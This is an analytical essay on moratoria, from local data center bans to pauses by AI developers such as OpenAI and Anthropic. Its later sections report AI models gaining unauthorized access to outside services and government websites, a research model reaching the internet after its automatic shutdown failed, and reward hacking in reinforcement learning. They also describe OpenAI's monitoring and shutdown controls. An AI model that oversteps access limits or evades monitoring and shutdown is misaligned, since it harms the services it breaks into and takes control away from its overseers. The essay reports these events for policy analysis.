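Nashville passed stricter zoning rules in July 2026 and let its data center ban end on December 1, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville's Data Center Moratorium Ends Dec. 1* (2026). Community groups wanted more time because they doubted the city would enforce the rules. The council did not extend the ban but moved ahead with a separate bill on how operators must plan to dismantle old data centers, The Nashville Focal reported the next day. Addressing an unresolved question separately seems better than extending the whole ban until every question is answered.

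Most of these bans stop very little. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that more than 300 moratoria were likely to delay only three, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the areas covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other bans didn't affect projects because of where they applied, which permits they covered or when they took effect. A rural county with no proposals can therefore study the subject without delaying a project. But in many places no developer is waiting for the rules, so nobody will complain if the county never writes them.

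States have begun to propose longer and larger bans. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause, which covers data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts and can last up to a year while officials build a "regulatory framework" (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* lists a South Dakota bill whose ban would end on a fixed date in June 2027 and a South Carolina bill that would block local approvals until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework". Because the South Carolina bill sets no end date, legislators who opposed data centers could keep the ban going by voting against every framework.

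### What separates the bans that produced rules

A promise to study the question is not enough to produce a decision. The Swiss ban and the Internet tax ban both came with studies, as did the three bans in the table that ended in decisions. Among the local moratoria whose text Bommarito analyzed, 64 percent state an intention to study the subject, but most have no plan for who will do what by when.

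It seems to matter more whether the people doing the work can also make the decision, or pass it to somebody who has to make it. The Interior Department wrote its own drilling rules, and New York's education commissioner had to read a study and make a decision. The Internet tax commission could only advise, and only with a two-thirds majority. Amazon had no power over Congress. Switzerland fits this pattern less well, since Parliament could have decided at any time and preferred not to.

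The consequences of missing the date also differ. If the ban on Internet taxes had ended, people might have faced new taxes. If the Swiss ban had ended, farmers could have sought licenses without settled rules on how their crops would affect the neighbors. Renewal was the safe choice for legislators in both cases. Germany's government could also have renewed its moratorium, but the moratorium's legal basis was weak and the reactors' owners had already begun to sue. New York's ban needed no renewal because it continued until the commissioner decided.

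Losses from delay only partly explain these outcomes. The explanation fits the drilling ban, which companies and workers wanted to end quickly. But states lost tax revenue throughout the Internet ban and complained for years without getting their way, and few people in New York were pressing for facial recognition in schools. Losses probably speed up a decision only when the people who bear them have influence over those who decide.

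The two bans that produced decisions fastest were also the shortest, and both followed disasters. Short bans may work better, or governments may have been under so much pressure after the disasters that they would have made rules quickly with or without a ban. Both explanations fit the seven cases equally well.

A set this small can in fact be made to support almost any theory. Three of the seven bans ended in a decision and four did not. Suppose some feature, such as having a chairman from outside politics, is present in each case purely at random, like the toss of a coin. The chance that it matches the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, is

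2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64.

That chance is small for a single feature, but somebody who looks at 20 unrelated features has about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. Allowing a single exception, as the discussion of Switzerland did above, raises the chance to 93 percent. The cases are also famous, and a short ban that ended quietly with a sensible rule is much less likely to become famous than one that lasted 20 years. The cases can therefore help show how a ban succeeds or fails, but they are a poor guide to how often each happens.

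Some of the communities that rewrote their data center rules during a ban might have managed without one. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere in the world, says it has no legal power to impose a general moratorium on them. In March 2025 it changed its rules while applications continued, and data centers in its main industrial districts now need individual approval. Bommarito points out that Loudoun has experienced planners and years of practice, which a township facing its first proposal lacks.

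Researchers could eventually settle some of this by studying the local bans, because there are hundreds of them and state laws set different requirements. Oregon requires a work plan and a timetable before a community can impose a moratorium. California requires a written progress report ten days before one expires, and North Carolina forbids an extension unless the community has taken all reasonable steps to finish. Many other states require none of these. Bommarito considers practice most orderly in the states with detailed laws, but that is a judgment about procedure, not a measurement of results. Most of the one-year bans from early 2026 expire in early 2027. Researchers could then compare the results in states with and without these requirements, provided they count every ban from the day it began.

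## Pauses by AI developers

AI companies can pause their own work without waiting for a legislature. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all of them to pause together. For at least six months, they would not train any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

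The organizers wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and settle who is liable when AI causes harm. The organizers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

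No major AI company paused. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

Governments acted on AI during those six months anyway. In April, Britain announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI. In June, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of large general models to its draft of the AI Act, and in July seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release. China went furthest, issuing binding rules on generative AI in July after its internet regulator published a draft in April and took comments for a month. The draft had required AI output to be true and accurate. The final version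 called for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted research that companies do not offer to the public.

This period gives a rough idea of what governments can do in half a year without a pause. The comparison is imperfect because the letter drew attention to the subject and may have caused some of the activity, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity probably caused more. Independent audits made the least progress. Some companies promised outside testing, and Anthropic published a policy in September that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities, but no shared system of audits existed by the end of the six months. A pause might have helped most with audits if companies had needed to pass one before restarting, but the letter set only a minimum length for the pause.

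### OpenAI's first pauses

Three years later, OpenAI paused some of its own work more than once. In the first case, a small one, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed when a limited group of staff used it. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The pause had a definite task and drew on evidence the company had not had before.

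Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company then stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked whether each job could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so the model can learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller ones continued.

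On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches that level, even if the company does not plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This partly answers Hahn's complaint that proposals for a pause leave out what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. OpenAI had set the trigger in advance, but it alone judged whether the safeguards were good enough to continue.

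OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on September 1, only 25 days after the slowdown began, and described stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, so many customers were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. A company that short of computing power may lose less by halting a training run, since it can use some of the freed machines to serve customers. OpenAI nevertheless says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

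The most concrete result of the August pause was better monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which is a large expense for a company to accept if its rivals do not.

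### The second incident

On September 20, 33 days after OpenAI described these changes, one of its research models gained internet access it should not have had. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

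OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would restart after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with more alignment work. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". These conditions are better than a date alone because they specify the work to be done, but they don't specify what the tests had to show.

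The second incident is mixed evidence about the first pause. The alert came in half the time OpenAI was aiming for, but the process for stopping the run did not work well. If this was the kind of alert that gave staff 30 minutes to act, they took about five times as long. OpenAI had also designed its August controls so that one compromised job alone could not open a path to the internet, but a model got out anyway.

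One possible explanation is that the company went back to work too soon. In the August post it had only "started implementing" its stronger requirements, so the two weeks ended with the security work unfinished. Another is that the work addressed the wrong fault. Engineers who had just seen models go unnoticed would naturally concentrate on detection and might assume that a shutdown would follow. A drill in which staff triggered a false alarm and timed the shutdown would probably have exposed the problem in August, without any pause.

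Better monitoring finds incidents that a company would previously have missed, so a second incident does not show that the first pause achieved nothing. Suppose models overstep their limits ten times in a month and the company notices two cases. After it improves its safeguards and monitoring, they overstep five times in a month and it notices four. Reported incidents would double even though actual incidents had halved. Several of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September had happened earlier in the summer, and Altman said that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe. To judge the pause, outsiders would need to know how many runs OpenAI monitored before and after it, and how often models overstepped their limits in each period.

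OpenAI restarted on October 1, six days after it announced the halt. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI had published three days before the restart, gives early guidelines for the evidence a company should assemble before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to keep the arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. So the company was still writing its test for continuing such runs in the week it decided to continue.

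OpenAI published more complete rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and require a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes address the September failure and suggest that the company learns from its pauses, though each time it has repaired the weakness that the last incident exposed.

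### Who outside could check

OpenAI's staff and directors made the decisions to stop and restart. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Legal duties add little at this stage, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company ties to European and Californian law, mainly concerns released models and covers internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements in places. That is to the company's credit, but it also means there may be no regulator to enforce those parts.

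The public had little chance to observe either pause. OpenAI's August post described the two-week halt in the past tense, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it the same day as still to come, so outsiders could easily misunderstand even the dates. OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25, five days after the incident, and gave no date for restarting.

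A company's new releases don't show whether it has paused training. OpenAI released a model with a critical cybersecurity rating four days after announcing the September halt, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). This need not contradict the pause, since a company can release a model it has already trained.

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures, including its report of the failed shutdown. A company is unlikely to invent an embarrassing failure, but OpenAI still chooses what to disclose and when. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June and that the authorities there heard about it only in September. Outsiders can sometimes find such cases. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into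 a US Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. But outsiders can study only what a model does in the outside world, so they miss most of what matters in a training pause, which happens inside the company.

In August OpenAI wrote only that it intended to involve external organizations. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. Anthropic has gone further by starting to work with embedded evaluators, the outsiders with employee-like access whom Amodei proposed. They could check computing records against the announced dates of a pause, watch a shutdown test, and read the documents on which a restart depends. But this access would not be enough if the company could dismiss the evaluators or veto what they publish.

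Verification matters even more if companies pause together. In September, Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, though Siddiqui reported that agreement might be difficult. Coordination also carries legal risk. TechSpot reported that Altman's and Amodei's calls for a slowdown had already helped bring about an antitrust lawsuit. The American government showed no sign of organizing a pause itself. President Trump told reporters in late September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

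OpenAI has since promised to work on common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a more specific plan from December. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI also proposes to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one common gauge of progress. But the plan does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check, so companies could agree to the plan and still disagree about whether anyone had to stop.

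### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would voluntarily delay a pretraining run by six weeks and try a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to help build its successors. Pretraining is the first main stage of a model's development, in which it learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. Amodei still opposes a full pause but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not specify what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

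The 14 days are far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require at first. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

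In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length, though the project considers this estimate slightly too low. A likely reason for the small effect is that researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run starts later but with better ones.

A waiting period works differently, because it slows the research itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 180 days to build a new generation of models with help from the previous model, and 120 days with help from the newest one. During a 60-day waiting period, it does 60/180, or a third, of the work with the previous model. The remaining two thirds takes 80 days with the newest one, so the generation takes 140 days instead of 120. Each generation adds 20 days of delay, for a total of 60 days after three. With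 a 14-day wait, each generation would lose a little under five days, for a total of 14 days after three. This growing delay fits Lifland's finding that the later milestone slips by nearly twice as much as the earlier one.

These estimates depend on generous assumptions. The figures for the longer waiting period are based on it starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. The figures for the 14-day period are based on it remaining in place throughout the rapid advance, but Anthropic has so far committed only to an experiment. If a rival without a waiting period is close behind, Anthropic's restraint might also do little to delay the capability's first appearance anywhere.

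The uncertainty is large even if all the assumptions hold. Lifland describes the 60- to 90-day results as medians of wide distributions, so some simulated delays were much longer or shorter. The model can't be checked against past cases because nobody has yet observed AI fully automating AI research. Its ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than any single number, since a waiting period stops the research that would continue if only one run were delayed.

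Anthropic's 14-day wait may be more useful as a trial than as a delay. Lifland sees value in practicing the technique, and a trial could show whether staff can tell which models count as significantly more capable, what work they would otherwise have given to the new model, and how much the company loses by waiting. If Anthropic published the results, legislators could use them to set the length of a legal waiting period. But a two-week trial would be a weak guide to the losses from a 90-day wait, because staff can postpone some work for two weeks with little harm but not for three months.

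There are no comparable estimates for OpenAI's pauses. The September halt was broader than a pretraining delay because it also stopped evaluations and the use of the company's strongest models with tools. Even so, if other research continued, it probably delayed OpenAI's progress by less than the length of the halt. The large run that stayed on hold after August may have set the company back more, depending on what it did with its researchers and computers in the meantime.

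### Time gained compared with the time rules take

None of these measures gives a government nearly enough time to write rules from scratch. American agencies have averaged 453 days just to turn a proposed rule into a final one. A two-month delay is about 13 percent of that, two weeks is 3 percent, and the two or three days from the pretraining delay are less than 1 percent. Even the longest estimate, five months, is only about a third. China's 2023 rules went from draft to final in about three months, but China's regulator does not face American procedures or courts.

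A short pause in AI development can still matter when a rule is nearly finished. If a dangerous capability is 18 months away and a rule will take 20, a two-month pause lets the rule arrive in time. If the rule will take 36 months, the country would still face the capability without the rule for 16 months, instead of 18. To benefit from a pause, officials would therefore need drafts and evidence ready before it begins, as the Interior Department had for its workplace safety rule in 2010.

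Sixty days is much more useful for a narrower decision, such as whether a company may use a particular model to build the next one. Evaluators could test the model, the company could respond, and an agency could extend the wait if the results were bad. Fourteen days would be tight even for this, given the Congressional Research Service's warning that the 30-day review in the federal framework may be too short.

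Companies can write rules for themselves much faster. OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines eight days after the September incident and its staged reviews less than two months after it. OpenAI wrote both in response to new evidence but did not put drafts out for public comment, so outsiders can't see which alternatives it rejected or whether criticism changed the result. The company can also revise these rules on its own. It has said it expects to "hit pause" again.
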